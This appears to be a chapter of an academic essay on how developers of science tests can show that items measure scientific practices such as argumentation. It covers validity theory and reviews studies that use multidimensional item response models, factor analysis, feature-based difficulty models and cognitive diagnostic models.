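If good curves are not enough to show that an item measures a scientific practice, a developer needs to know what evidence would be. Psychologists disagree about this because they disagree about what makes a test valid.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, hold that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. To validate a test, a researcher derives predictions from the network and checks them. One of their examples is the "ability to plan experiments", which science educators would now call a practice. For an item on arguing from evidence, a researcher might predict that students who succeed on it also write better arguments, that debaters outperform equally knowledgeable non-debaters, and that teaching argument raises scores. Cronbach and Meehl would also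 want someone to watch students work, which they call one of the best informal ways to find out why scores vary.

A fitted model arguably has a modest role in supporting validity. Correlations between items support validity only if the theory predicts them, and high internal consistency can even lower validity. But statistics can seriously weaken a claim about what a test measures. In one analysis of a test of interpreting data, scores reflected reasoning skills but also, strongly, a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true" whatever the item said. Analyzing the answers was enough to show that something irrelevant affected the scores.

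On this view, a developer can never conclusively prove an interpretation. Researchers adopt it if its predictions keep succeeding, and the developer has to give it up if the predictions keep failing.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on test scores. It lists six aspects of validity: content, substantive, structural, generalizability, external and consequential. A fitted item response model mainly addresses the structural aspect. The substantive aspect covers the thinking behind the answers, so the developer of an argumentation item would need evidence that students do argue when they answer it. The generalizability aspect covers whether the result holds for other tasks and students, and the consequential aspect covers what happens when teachers act on it. The same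 evidence might justify using an item to start a class discussion but not to grade students on their ability to argue.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think that this tradition has complicated a simple idea. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They therefore think researchers should study the processes by which the attribute affects the answers, rather than its relations to other attributes.

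In his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), Borsboom argues that correlation can't settle what a test measures. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, but a device that responds to sound does not measure light. Similarly, scores on an item that tests only knowledge could closely track skill in arguing. Borsboom also objects that psychology's networks of laws are too sketchy to single out one attribute. A description such as "whatever improves with physics teaching and goes with good grades" fits knowledge of forces and skill in arguing about them equally well.

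On the causal account, a metre stick is a valid measure of length even for rods that are all the same length, because it would detect a difference if there were one. By the same logic, the item with the graph of a cart's speed could be a valid measure of interpreting data even in a class where everyone reads the graph correctly.

Borsboom also accepts that one test can be valid for several attributes at once, so an intelligence test is also valid for reading ability if differences in reading affect the scores. An argument item could then be valid for argument, reading and knowledge of Newton's laws. It would be true that the item measures argument, but a teacher still couldn't tell whether a low score came from weak argument. Borsboom treats how well a test measures an attribute as a separate question, but a teacher needs to know both whether the item measures argument and how well it does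 so.

Despite these limits, the causal account seems the most useful of the three for practices, because it focuses on what people do, and a practice is something people do. It also suggests an experiment in which researchers randomly assign half of a class to practise arguing from evidence. Everyone would then take the argument items and plain items on the same core ideas, and researchers would record some students thinking aloud as they answered. The best result for the developer would be a clear gain on the argument items, little or no gain on the plain ones, and recordings of the trained students using the evidence to reach their answers. If scores on both kinds of item improved equally, the training might simply have taught the physics.

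## Whether practices form a dimension separate from core ideas

Test developers who already have students' answers usually compare two statistical models, which takes less time than spending weeks teaching half a class to argue from evidence. One model assumes a single ability and the other assumes two, and the developers check which fits the answers better. If the two-ability model fits better, and the items that call for a scientific practice are the ones that need the extra ability, the practice seems separate from knowledge of the core idea. Researchers have done this with several science tests, and their results seem to conflict.

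### A model with two abilities

The two-ability model adds a term to the equation for a single item:

logit P = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, P / (1 − P). Here θ₁ could be a student's knowledge of a core idea and θ₂ the student's skill in arguing from evidence. Each ability has its own discrimination, a₁ or a₂, and a larger b still makes the item harder.

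An item measures only knowledge if a₂ = 0 and only argument if a₁ = 0. Psychologists call a test multidimensional between items if every item measures only one of the two, and multidimensional within items if some items have both discriminations above zero. An item that asks students to argue about forces presumably has both above zero, because students need to know something about forces to answer it.

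In this equation, a surplus of one ability also makes up for a shortage of the other. Take an item with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 1. A student with θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0 has a 73% chance of a right answer. So does a student with θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 3, who knows very little physics but argues very well. That seems unrealistic for an item that requires both abilities. An alternative model multiplies two probabilities, one for each ability, so a student with a 90% chance of knowing the physics and a 20% chance of constructing the argument has only an 18% chance of a right answer. This model has more parameters and is harder to fit. When Stewart and colleagues tried it on the FCI, the estimates did not converge. The studies discussed below all use models in which the abilities add.

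### Items that all mix knowledge and practice

Suppose that every item on a test calls for an argument, and that every item draws on knowledge and argument in the same ratio, so that a₂ = k·a₁ throughout. Then

logit P = a₁θ₁ + k·a₁θ₂ − b = a₁(θ₁ + kθ₂) − b

The two abilities now appear only in the sum θ₁ + kθ₂. Students with the same sum have the same chance of success on every item, however different they are. In this example k is 0.5 for the two argument items:

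| Item | a₁ | a₂ | b | P if θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0 | P if θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument about a collision | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Argument about a falling ball | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Plain question on Newton's third law | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The argument items cannot distinguish students who know more physics from students who argue better. Adding more students or more items of the same kind would not help.

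The ratio k cannot be estimated either. If both abilities follow a normal distribution, their weighted sum does too, whatever k is and however strongly the abilities are correlated. Once the analyst sets the standard deviation of the sum to 1, as usual, the result is the ordinary two-parameter model with a single θ. The fit is therefore the same whether k is 2, 0.5 or 0, even though k = 0 means that the items do not measure argument at all.

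The plain question breaks the tie because it mixes the abilities in a different ratio. Even then, the data show only that two dimensions are needed, not which two. An analyst could describe the same students by the sum and difference of θ₁ and θ₂, adjust the discriminations to match, and get the same probabilities. To get a dimension that can be called "argument", the analyst has to read the items and set a₂ = 0 for some of them.

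### Looking for practices on existing tests

Researchers have often searched the FCI for hidden structure, so it is an obvious place to look for a practice dimension. They have mostly used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers go together and serves much the same purpose as the model above. *Extending Modified Module Analysis to Include Correct Responses* (2020) lists the results of several studies. Huffman and Heller found two factors among 145 high school students and one among 750 university students. Scott, Schumayer and Gray needed five factors for 2,150 college students. Another team, with 427 students, needed five at the start of the course and six at the end.

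Some of this disagreement comes from the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors, since different rules can give different numbers of factors for the same data. Stewart and colleagues could justify nine factors for their data by one criterion, six by another and five by several others. The ninth factor explained only 3.6% of the variation in scores. Huffman and Heller's rule, which required each new factor to explain at least 5 to 10% of the variation, would have yielded two factors from the same data.

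None of the nine factors looks like a practice. Because shared scenarios and near-duplicate questions accounted for much of the structure, Stewart and colleagues removed the questions responsible and analysed the remaining 18. They found six factors, which still made little sense as physics. For example, the factor for Newton's third law also included two questions unrelated to the law.

They then wrote their own model from experts' solutions, listing the principles needed for each question. It included one step that comes close to a practice, the inference that if one quantity stays constant while another starts smaller and ends larger, the two must be equal at some moment. The model fitted better once they removed this step, but that is weak evidence against a reasoning dimension, because the step applied to only one question and some experts had answered it without that step. Also, removing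 a term without adding another cannot truly improve a model's fit, so the improvement must come from the numerical estimation.

The FCI was unlikely to show whether practices form a dimension separate from core ideas, because only two of its 30 questions require any practice. Two questions can show that answers to them are correlated, but they are too few to identify what they have in common.

Large-scale tests have more items, but they can also look one-dimensional when their designers intended several dimensions. Malcom (2024), in *Investigating Content Multidimensionality in a Large-scale Science Assessment*, reanalysed data from the 2015 science test of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), an international survey of 15-year-olds. The test's framework divides science into life, physical and earth science, and Malcom read it as supporting a model with several dimensions,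 but the statistical analysis favoured one dimension for practical purposes. Biology and geology are distinct subjects, but scores on them can form one dimension because students who are good at one are usually good at the other. The same could be true of knowledge and argument.

### Argument and the structure of matter

Chiu had a better chance of finding a practice dimension, because the test Chiu analysed contained many items that call for argument and many that do not. The 278 students who took it in 2014 were in grades 8 and 10 in a large urban school district on the US West Coast. The test's 39 items belonged to three tasks, about chopping onions, gas particles in a container and sugar dissolving in water.

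Twenty items measured argumentation. In one, two students disagree about why people cry when they cut onions, and the respondent has to state one student's idea. The hardest argumentation items require the respondent to compare two arguments and construct a better one. Another seven items, which Chiu calls embedded content items, were about the science in the same context, for example how a chemical from an onion could get into someone's eye. The last twelve were plain content items, such as one on the arrangement of molecules in ice, water and water vapour. Graders used one scoring scale for argumentation and another for all the content items.

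Chiu first fitted a model with a single ability. Every item fitted acceptably, so a developer who checked only item fit would have had no reason to try a model with more than one. But a model with separate abilities for argument and content fitted significantly better (chi-square 66.59, with 2 degrees of freedom). The estimated correlation between the two abilities, which already allows for measurement error, was 0.75, so they share a little over half their variance.

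Students might also do well or badly on a whole task for reasons unrelated to either ability. A student who has cooked a lot may find every item about onions easier. To allow for this, Chiu gave each student three extra terms, one per task, and assumed the terms were independent of each other and of the main abilities. The table compares all five models. Deviance measures how badly a model fits, and Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter. Lower values are better for both.

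| Model | Parameters | Deviance | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 59 | 12,679.5 | 12,797.5 |
| Argument and content | 61 | 12,612.9 | 12,734.9 |
| One ability, with task effects | 62 | 12,533.3 | 12,657.3 |
| Argument, embedded content and plain content | 64 | 12,523.8 | 12,651.8 |
| Argument and content, with task effects | 64 | 12,458.0 | 12,586.0 |

The last model fits best, and in it the correlation between argument and content falls to 0.68. (Chiu also reports a criterion called BIC, but the printed values appear to use base-10 logarithms where the formula needs natural ones. Correcting them leaves the same model in first place.)

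Starting from a model with one ability, separating argument from content lowers the deviance by about 67, while adding the three tasks lowers it by about 146. Whether a question was about onions or sugar therefore mattered more to the pattern of answers than whether it asked for an argument. Separating argument from content still lowers the deviance by a further 75 after the tasks are in the model, so the task effects don't account for the separation.

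### What the second dimension might be

Chiu may not have found a dimension for argument. The embedded content items are a useful check, because they measure the same science as the plain content items and graders scored both on the same scale. If the only important division were between knowing and arguing, the two sets of content items should correlate almost perfectly with each other and less well with the argument items.

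Chiu's model with three abilities gave a different pattern. Embedded content correlated at 0.69 with argument and at only 0.62 with plain content, while plain content correlated at 0.66 with argument. The two sets of content items therefore correlated no more strongly with each other than either did with the argument items. These differences are small, and there were only seven embedded items, so the exact order may be due to chance. But a correlation as low as 0.62 between the two content sets is hard to explain if the test items differ only in the practice they require.

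One explanation is shared context, since the embedded and argument items are about the same onions. None of Chiu's five models includes both the three item types and the task effects, so it is unclear how distinct the two kinds of content item would be after accounting for context.

Response format is another possible explanation. Five of the seven embedded items required a written answer, while ten of the twelve plain items were multiple choice. The onion item about the two students' ideas also requires writing. If most of the argument items do, willingness or ability to write could be part of what separates them from plain content. Chiu went on to analyse format and other item features, but as explanations of difficulty rather than of this separation.

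Reading ability is a third possible explanation. An item about a disagreement has to describe both sides, and 110 of the 278 students had once been classified as English learners. A student who understands molecules could still lose points on the argument items by confusing the two speakers.

The sample may also have exaggerated the separation. About 61% of the students were classified as gifted. If that narrowed the range of knowledge in the group, it would tend to lower the correlation between knowledge and anything else.

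Even if none of these explanations is right, it is unclear what we can conclude about arguing from a correlation of 0.68. Chiu models each argument item as measuring argument alone. But *Coordinating Assessments with a Learning Progression* (Wilson, Yao and Osborne, 2024), from the same project, describes scientific argumentation as a competency that requires both content knowledge and practice. On that view, the "argument" ability in Chiu's model combines the two.

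Suppose that skill in arguing is uncorrelated with knowledge, and that scores on argument items depend w times as much on knowledge as on skill. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the mixture and knowledge is w / √(w² + 1), which equals 0.68 when w is about 0.93. Chiu's estimate could therefore arise if arguing and knowing were unrelated but the argument items drew on both about equally. It could also arise if the items measured only skill in arguing and people who know more tend to argue better. The two explanations fit equally well but have different consequences for teachers, because under the first, a student who learns more chemistry will score higher on argument without arguing any better.

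### Scoring the same answer three ways

Items can differ in context, format and length. A researcher can avoid some of these differences by scoring a single answer more than once. Castle (2018), in *Measuring Multidimensional Science Learning*, did this with 369 pupils in grades 4 to 6 in Massachusetts and Vermont. One item asks pupils to work out the weight of coffee beans from the weight of the full container, predict the beans' weight after grinding, and argue for their answer.

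The 20 items yielded 64 scores. Twenty concerned a core idea (the structure and properties of matter), 22 a crosscutting concept (scale, proportion and quantity) and 22 a practice (arguing from evidence). Castle compared models with one, two and three abilities.

| Model | Parameters | Deviance |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 204 | 16,460.5 |
| Argument, and everything else | 206 | 16,388.2 |
| All three separate | 209 | 16,370.5 |

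Separating argument from the core idea and the crosscutting concept lowers the deviance by 72. Separating those two from each other lowers it by only another 18. (Castle reports a chi-square of 109.76 for the comparison of one ability with three, but the deviances differ by 90.02.) The correlations show the same pattern, with 0.89 between the core idea and the crosscutting concept, 0.80 between argument and the core idea, and 0.73 between argument and the crosscutting concept.

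This is better evidence for a practice dimension than the difference between Chiu's item types, since all three scores come from answers about the same coffee beans. But 14 of the 22 argument scores fitted badly in the model with one ability, and 11 still did when argument had its own dimension. Castle thinks differences between raters probably contributed. A rater who is stricter about what counts as evidence affects all the argument scores they give and none of the others, which could make argument look more separate than it is.

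Item format also affected fit. Castle prepared four of the argument prompts in both written-response and multiple-choice versions, and the multiple-choice version fitted worse in every pair. Some pupils may have formed an argument and then looked for the closest option, while others only judged the options given.

Castle argues that separate scores would still help teachers, because about half the pupils had estimates on two of the dimensions that differed by at least one standard deviation. Measurement error could explain many of these gaps. They were most common between argument and the crosscutting concept, where 31% of pupils had one. The reliabilities of these estimates were 0.70 and 0.38, where 1 means no measurement error. Even if the two abilities were identical, errors of that size would produce a gap of at least one standard deviation in about 31% of pupils, assuming normally distributed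 estimates. A teacher who gave a pupil extra practice in argument because of such a gap would often be responding to measurement error.

Castle also split the pupils into low, medium and high scorers. Among high scorers, the correlation between argument and the crosscutting concept ranged from 0.68 to 0.93, depending on which dimension defined the groups. In the other two groups it ranged from −0.54 to 0.21. Castle suggests that pieces of understanding may come together as pupils learn more, which would fit the view that a practice and a core idea eventually form one integrated ability. I am wary of these numbers because there is little other evidence to support them, the groups were small, and selecting pupils by their scores distorts correlations within each group.

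### Items built to integrate all three dimensions

Castle had the same answers scored a second time, with one overall score per answer. Castle fitted a single ability to these holistic scores and had no real alternative, because each score already combined the core idea, the crosscutting concept and the practice.

Kaldaras, Akaeze and Krajcik (2021), in *A Methodology for Determining and Validating Latent Factor Dimensionality*, studied tests designed so that each item called for a core idea, a crosscutting concept and a practice at once. Kaldaras (2020), in *Developing and Validating NGSS-Aligned 3D Learning Progression for Electrical Interactions*, gives the details. The tests covered two units of a ninth-grade physical science course, and each had eight open-ended items. In one item, students watch a video in which a rod and a piece of fur attract paper only after someone has rubbed them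 together. They draw a model of what happens to the rod and the fur, and describe the process. Graders gave each answer a single score from 0 to 3.

The sample was 899 students from 11 schools. Kaldaras used data from 322 students to explore how many factors would explain the answers, and data from the other 577 to check the result. On the Unit 1 test, a single factor fitted well. The comparative fit index was 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation was 0.047, where 0 is a perfect fit, and Kaldaras accepted anything below 0.08. Models with two, three or four factors produced impossible results, such as negative variances. One factor also fitted the second group's answers well, both before and after the unit.

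Kaldaras concludes that the three dimensions form a single construct, as the National Research Council's *Framework* implies, and that students cannot understand the content deeply without the practices. The data do not support a conclusion that strong. Every item on the test called for a practice, so there was no item like the plain question on Newton's third law for comparison. As the algebra above shows, items that all mix knowledge and practice in the same ratio produce one factor however separate the abilities are. They also produce one factor if the practice contributes nothing.

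The scoring guide is a reason to take this last possibility seriously. An answer about the rod and fur earns 1 point if it says static makes the paper stick, 2 if it says charge moves from one object to the other, and 3 if it explains what happens using electrons in atoms. The guide mentions modelling and cause and effect at every level, but the levels differ mainly in their physics.

In Unit 1, five items asked students to develop a model and three asked for an explanation, all about electrical interactions, and the two practices did not form separate factors. This narrower result is some evidence against the idea that each practice on the *Framework*'s list is a distinct ability, though eight items provide little information for detecting a second factor.

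Kaldaras found two factors on the Unit 2 test. The first five items were about energy and asked for models, and the last three were about chemical reactions and asked for explanations. Kaldaras interprets the factors as the two topics, but the practice changed at the same point as the topic. The topic interpretation is probably right, because modelling and explaining did not separate in Unit 1, where the topic stayed the same. The correlation between the factors rose from 0.78 before the unit to 0.93 after it, according to the values Kaldaras used to calculate reliability.

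That change fits Kaldaras's warning that the number of dimensions depends partly on what students have been taught. Students from a more traditional course might show two dimensions on the same items.

### Why the results differ

Chiu and Kaldaras seem to disagree about whether practices are separate from core ideas, but their tests could give these different results even if their students were exactly alike.

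| Test | Scores that leave out the practice | Scores that include it | Structure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu | 19 | 20 | Argument and content, correlated at 0.68 with task effects |
| Castle, separate scoring | 42 | 22 | Three abilities, with argument the most distinct |
| Castle, holistic scoring | 0 | 20 | One ability, the only structure fitted |
| Kaldaras, Unit 1 | 0 | 8 | One factor |
| Kaldaras, Unit 2 | 0 | 8 | Two factors, divided by both topic and practice |

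Separate abilities appear only when some of the scores leave the practice out. If Chiu's students took a test made up entirely of integrated items that mixed the practice and core ideas in similar proportions, one ability would probably be enough to explain their answers. A developer's choice of items and scoring guide therefore largely determines whether the practice appears as a separate dimension.

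Kaldaras would not regard this as a defect, and argues that test developers should avoid measuring the three dimensions separately. That is reasonable for a test whose score is meant to describe the dimensions in combination, but a single factor on such a test isn't evidence that students combine them.

Chiu's and Castle's results suggest that argument items share something beyond knowledge, but each test covered only one area of science, the structure and properties of matter. The results therefore can't show whether what the items share is a general skill in argument or, as the integrated view holds, a skill tied to the topic.

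A test with several topics could. Suppose it covers energy, forces and matter, with five plain items and five argument items on each, which makes it as long as the FCI. For an argument item about energy, an analyst could fit

logit P = a·(knowledge of energy) + c·(general skill in argument) + d·(skill in arguing about energy) − b

and use matching equations for the other two topics. The plain items would have only the first term. If arguing is a general ability, c should be clearly above zero. If the ability is integrated with each core idea, c should be close to zero and d should not. If the argument items measure only knowledge, both should be close to zero.

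Thirty items is not many for so many terms, and the developer would need a few thousand students. The plain items would also need the same contexts and response format as the argument items, and a similar amount of reading. Otherwise a student who writes fluently would do better than expected on argument items in all three topics, and the analyst would mistake that fluency for skill in argument.

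## Whether practice demands explain which items are hard

If an item calls for an argument, removing that demand should make the item easier, because students who know the physics but argue badly would no longer lose the point. This is a stricter check than looking for a second dimension, because the developer has to predict in advance which items will be hard and why.

### Difficulty as a sum of features

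In an ordinary Rasch model, the program estimates a separate difficulty for every item. Fischer's linear logistic test model, published in 1973, keeps the Rasch equation but builds each difficulty from features of the item:

b = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x records whether the item has a certain feature, usually as 1 or 0, and each weight w is how many logits that feature adds to the item's difficulty. People code the features by reading the items, and the program estimates the weights from students' answers.

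Suppose four items cover two core ideas, forces and energy, each with and without a request for an argument. The forces item that doesn't ask for an argument has a difficulty of −1. Switching the topic to energy adds 0.5, and asking for an argument adds 1.

| Item | Energy | Argument | b | P at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces, plain | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.73 |
| Energy, plain | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
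| Forces, with argument | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Energy, with argument | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

The model uses three weights to produce four difficulties, so the answers can show that the model is wrong. If the last item had a difficulty of 1.5, argument would add one logit to a question about forces and two to a question about energy, and no single weight for argument would fit both. The analyst could add a fourth weight for the combination of energy and argument, but four weights can reproduce any four difficulties, so the model would no longer predict anything.

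The weight for argument describes how much harder the demand for argument makes items for students on average. It does not show whether the students who lose the point are the ones who argue badly. Even a large weight would not show that the item measures skill in arguing, because features unrelated to that skill, such as pale grey type, also make a question harder. A weight of zero would not show that students skip the practice, because they may all be good at it.

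Fischer's model also assumes that two items with the same features are exactly equally hard. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) describes a version that relaxes this assumption by giving each item its own term for difficulty the features don't explain. It also cites a study in which features such as complex syntax accounted for about 65% of the variance in difficulty on a reading test for teachers, so the approach can work well.

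### What made Chiu's items hard

Chiu applied Fischer's model to the 39 items about onions, gas and sugar. The coded features were item type, the task the item belonged to, response format, kind of picture, and whether the text contained a word from a standard list of academic vocabulary, such as "predict" or "structure". The effects within each feature add up to zero, so only the differences between them matter.

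| Feature | Effect on difficulty, in logits |
|---|---|
| Type | Plain content +0.43; argument +0.07; embedded content −0.49 |
| Task | Gas +0.06; onions +0.01; sugar −0.07 |
| Format | Multiple choice +0.75; written answer −0.75 |
| Picture | Illustration +0.24; schematic diagram +0.06; none −0.31 |
| Academic words | None +0.15; at least one −0.15 |

With the other features held constant, the argument items were 0.36 logits easier than the plain content items, though they should be the hardest type if asking for an argument makes an item harder. They were 0.56 logits harder than the embedded content items. The embedded items are arguably the better comparison because they share the argument items' contexts, but there were only seven of them and the model fitted them badly.

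More surprisingly, multiple-choice items were 1.5 logits harder than written ones, the reverse of what earlier studies had found. Chiu points out that some written items only ask students to state somebody's claim, while others ask them to explain how evidence supports an answer. Items labeled "argument" span the same range, so the label's average effect is a poor measure of how much harder arguing makes an item.

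The difficulties predicted from the features correlated at 0.61 with the freely estimated ones, so the features account for about 37% of the variance in the estimated difficulties. The feature-based model fitted far worse than one with a separate difficulty for each item (AIC 17,611 against 12,798).

Chiu's standard errors for the effects are only 0.02 to 0.04 logits. These are much too small, because the model assumes that the coded features fully explain differences in difficulty between items. If the difficulties of items with identical features had a standard deviation of 1 logit, a comparison of 20 argument items with 12 plain ones would have a standard error of about 0.37 logits, as large as the gap Chiu found. The puzzling result that academic words make items easier could also come from this variation between items. Testing more students would not help much, because the problem is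 having too few items.

In one test made up entirely of practice items, text complexity and pictures also helped explain which items were hard. Krell, Khan and van Driel (2021), in *Analyzing Cognitive Demands of a Scientific Reasoning Test*, studied 243 trainee science teachers in Australia, Canada and the UK. The test had 21 multiple-choice items, three for each of seven skills, such as generating hypotheses, planning investigations and testing models. The skill an item tested explained 42% of the variance in difficulty on its own. Adding three measures of text complexity and whether the item had a picture raised this to 75%.

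Those figures overstate how well the models explain difficulty. In an ordinary regression on 21 items, six features unrelated to difficulty would explain about 30% of the variance on average, and ten would explain about 50%. Krell and colleagues used six weights for the skills and ten in the larger model. The usual adjustment for the number of weights lowers the figure for the skills from 42% to about 17%, and the figure for the larger model from 75% to about 50%.

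In the smaller statistical model, the three skills that involve scientific models had clear effects on item difficulty, but these effects disappeared when text and pictures were added. Every item on judging the purpose of a model had a picture, and no item on questions, hypotheses or planning did, so Krell and colleagues suspect that the apparent effect of the skill was an effect of the pictures. The other differences between skills remained, but they are weak evidence because each skill had only three items.

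### Counting the links in an argument

Chiu's project also had a more specific prediction than "argument items are harder". Jonathan Osborne and colleagues had proposed a learning progression for argumentation, an ordered description of how students get better at it. The progression draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of an argument as a claim, the evidence for it, and a warrant connecting the two.

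At the lowest level, students state or recognise a claim or a piece of evidence by itself. At the next level, they supply or recognise a warrant, which links a claim to evidence. At the highest level, they handle two or more warrants, for example by explaining why one argument is stronger than another. This order is based on the idea that each extra link makes a task harder because working memory is limited.

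Wilson and colleagues tested this with 20 items and 347 eighth-graders. In one task, three students disagree about what happens to sugar in hot water. Paul says it disappears for good, Mary says it is still there unchanged, and Laura says it has become a new substance. The respondent sees five pieces of evidence, such as the sweet taste of the water, and must say which support or challenge each claim.

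The difficulties did not follow the predicted order at first. The pattern was unclear when the researchers included partly correct answers, so they looked only at full marks, but the levels still overlapped. They then dropped five items that were out of order and only weakly related to the rest of the test. They also moved one item from the top level to the bottom, because students could get full marks on it by picking a method of desalination and copying a reason from the text. After that, six of the nine lowest-level items fell in one band of difficulty, and all four remaining middle-level items fell in a higher one. In all, 11 of the original 20 items ended up where the progression puts them.

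Wilson and colleagues see this as support for the progression, though they ask for new data. The support is weak because they dropped items partly for not fitting the prediction. The one item left at the top level had a factor loading of 0.22, which measures how strongly it is related to the other items. Four of the five items they removed had higher loadings, but they kept this one, and it fell where the progression predicted. Students who earned 2 points on it were also less able on average than those who earned 1.

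Two of the sugar items have the same wording, except that one asks which evidence best supports Paul and the other asks which best supports Mary. The progression puts both at the lowest level, but Mary's item was much harder. Of the five pieces of evidence, only one supports Paul, while four support Mary. After seeing the result, Osborne and colleagues proposed that Mary's item was harder because students had to weigh those four against each other. This explanation is easy to test by writing a version with only one piece of evidence for Mary.

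A separate presentation by Henderson and Osborne, in *Assessing Scientific Practices*, reports better results. Their development process included giving items to more than 600 students. The average difficulty was −1.39 for items without a warrant, 0.46 for items with one, and 1.10 for items with two or more. Neighbouring levels overlapped, since the hardest item without a warrant was at 0.31 and the easiest with one was at −0.62. Still, the averages are in the predicted order, and the gap between items without a warrant and items with one is large.

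Items with more links also tend to require more reading, writing and chemistry, so predicting difficulty from the length of a good answer might have put the items in much the same order.

### Which skills an item requires

Wilson and colleagues placed items on a single ability scale. Cognitive diagnostic models instead classify each student as having or lacking each skill on a list. The analyst starts with a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill, and enters a 1 wherever an item requires a skill.

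The best-known of these models is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". For each item,

P(correct) = (1 − s)^η · g^(1−η)

where η is 1 if the student has every skill that the Q-matrix lists for the item, and 0 if any is missing. The slipping parameter, s, is the chance that a student with all the skills still gets the item wrong. The guessing parameter, g, is the chance that a student who lacks at least one gets it right.

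Suppose an item requires a student both to know Newton's third law and to construct an argument, with s = 0.1 and g = 0.2. A student with both skills has a 90% chance of success. A student who knows the law but cannot argue has a 20% chance, the same as someone with neither skill. Strength in one skill cannot make up for weakness in the other, as it can in the models that add two abilities.

In a Q-matrix, a 1 records the claim that an item requires a practice, and students' answers can provide evidence against that claim. If students who seem to lack the practice do just as well on the item as those who have it, the 1 is probably a mistake. As with the two-ability models, this check works only if some items require the knowledge without the practice.

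Le, Nissen and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories*, fitted DINA to the answers of 19,889 students. They wanted a bank of items for a new adaptive test, which *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) has since presented as a test of fine-grained learning objectives. They took their list of skills from the objectives that physics instructors set for their courses:

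- *Apply vectors*: manipulating vectors in more than one dimension, or handling a change of sign in one dimension.
- *Conceptual relationships*: identifying a relationship between variables, or the situations in which it applies.
- *Algebra*: rearranging one or more equations.
- *Visualizations*: getting information from a graph or similar figure, or creating one.

At least two of three coders read each item, and all three then agreed on its codes. A statistical check of the Q-matrix against the students' answers flagged 26 of the 306 codes for change. After reviewing these, the coders accepted 13 of the changes and refitted the model to the same answers.

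| Inventory | Students | Vectors | Conceptual relationships | Algebra | Visualizations | RMSEA | SRMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCI, 30 items | 12,932 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| FMCE, 47 items | 5,510 | 18 | 47 | 0 | 19 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| Energy and Momentum Conceptual Survey, 25 items | 1,447 | 5 | 23 | 2 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.041 |

*Number of items requiring each skill, and two measures of misfit, from Le and colleagues. Lower values mean better fit.*

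Le and colleagues judged the fit satisfactory for the FCI and the energy and momentum test, but not for the FMCE. Looser models did not explain the poor fit, nor did separate analyses by half of the FMCE or by type of course.

Most of the model's reported accuracies for classifying students are above 0.9. They come from simulation, so they describe how often the model would be right if its assumptions held. The highest, 0.98, is for conceptual relationships on the FMCE, where all 47 items require the skill. Students classified as lacking that skill are therefore those predicted to do badly on every item, whatever the reason.

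These four skills match scientific practices only partly, and none of them is argument. Conceptual relationships is mostly knowledge of core ideas. Algebra and vectors are closer to using mathematics, though the *Framework*'s practice involves more than rearranging an equation. Visualizations looks most like analysing data, but Le and colleagues found it in 19 FMCE items, while Laverty and Caballero found no data analysis on that test. A student can pick out the graph that matches a described motion without analysing any data.

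Revising the Q-matrix on the same answers is less of a problem than it may seem. With this many students, random error would rarely produce a suggested change, and the coders rejected half the suggestions rather than simply following the data. But the check can only show that an item behaves like other items with the same label, not that the label is right.

For example, the coders did not initially mark question 7 of the FCI, about a steel ball on a string, as requiring conceptual relationships, but changed the coding when the analysis suggested it. Yet Yasuda and colleagues found many false positives on this question, which DINA can only model as guessing.

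A stricter check would freeze the coding, have the same coders label new items before any student sees them, and predict who will get them right. Holding back half the students would be easier, but it would still test the coding on the old items, including any peculiarities that led to the revision.

### Writing matched versions

Coding existing items can never fully remove the doubt that Krell and colleagues raised about pictures. Items that require the practice also tend to have longer texts, different topics and different formats, and no model can fully separate features that nearly always occur together. A developer can avoid this problem by writing several versions of an item and assigning them to students at random.

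Schwippert, Zilz and Höttecke, in *Difficulty-Generating Features of Text-based Physics Tasks*, did this with 414 students in grades 9 and 10 in Hamburg. They wrote 20 texts about electricity, each about 200 words long, and three multiple-choice questions for each text. Each question required students to recall a fact, make a simple connection or judgement, or generate something more complex, such as an explanation with several linked causes. Students received randomly assigned booklets and never saw the same text twice. About 100 students answered each question.

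The kind of thinking a question required had a clear effect on its difficulty. Recall questions were 1.36 logits easier than the most demanding ones, so the odds of a right answer were almost four times as high. Questions that required a simple connection were 0.82 logits easier. Neither the number of facts students had to take from the text nor the number of mental steps made a systematic difference. This fits poorly with the argumentation progression, in which difficulty should rise with the number of elements a student has to combine, although Schwippert and colleagues counted different elements.

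The experiment shares a weakness with Wilson and colleagues' analysis. After a pilot study, Schwippert and colleagues removed items that departed clearly from the expected order of difficulty and revised 46 others, partly to make their difficulties fit that order. The main study therefore shows that people can write items that follow the intended order after a round of corrections, but not that the theory predicts the order of new items.

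Random assignment also balances only the students, so the versions may still differ in more than the thinking they require. The harder questions could have more abstract circuit diagrams, for instance. Reading still mattered, as scores on a general language test explained 11% of the variance in electricity test scores, compared with 5% for scores on a broader physics test.

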